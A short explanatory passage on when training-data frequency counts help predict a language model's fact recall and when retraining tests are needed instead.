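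Frequency works best for predicting which facts a model will recall, averaged over many facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying a relevant document reduces a model's dependence on having seen a fact often, so a developer could use frequency to decide when a model should look something up. Gottesman and colleagues found that the more often two entities appear together in training, the harder it is to override the model's knowledge about them by putting a different fact in the prompt, so counts could indicate which outdated facts will be hardest to correct this way. Counts are much less reliable for decisions about deleting a particular document, teaching a general skill or preventing an unwanted trait. For those decisions, developers would need to test the change by retraining, at least on a smaller model.
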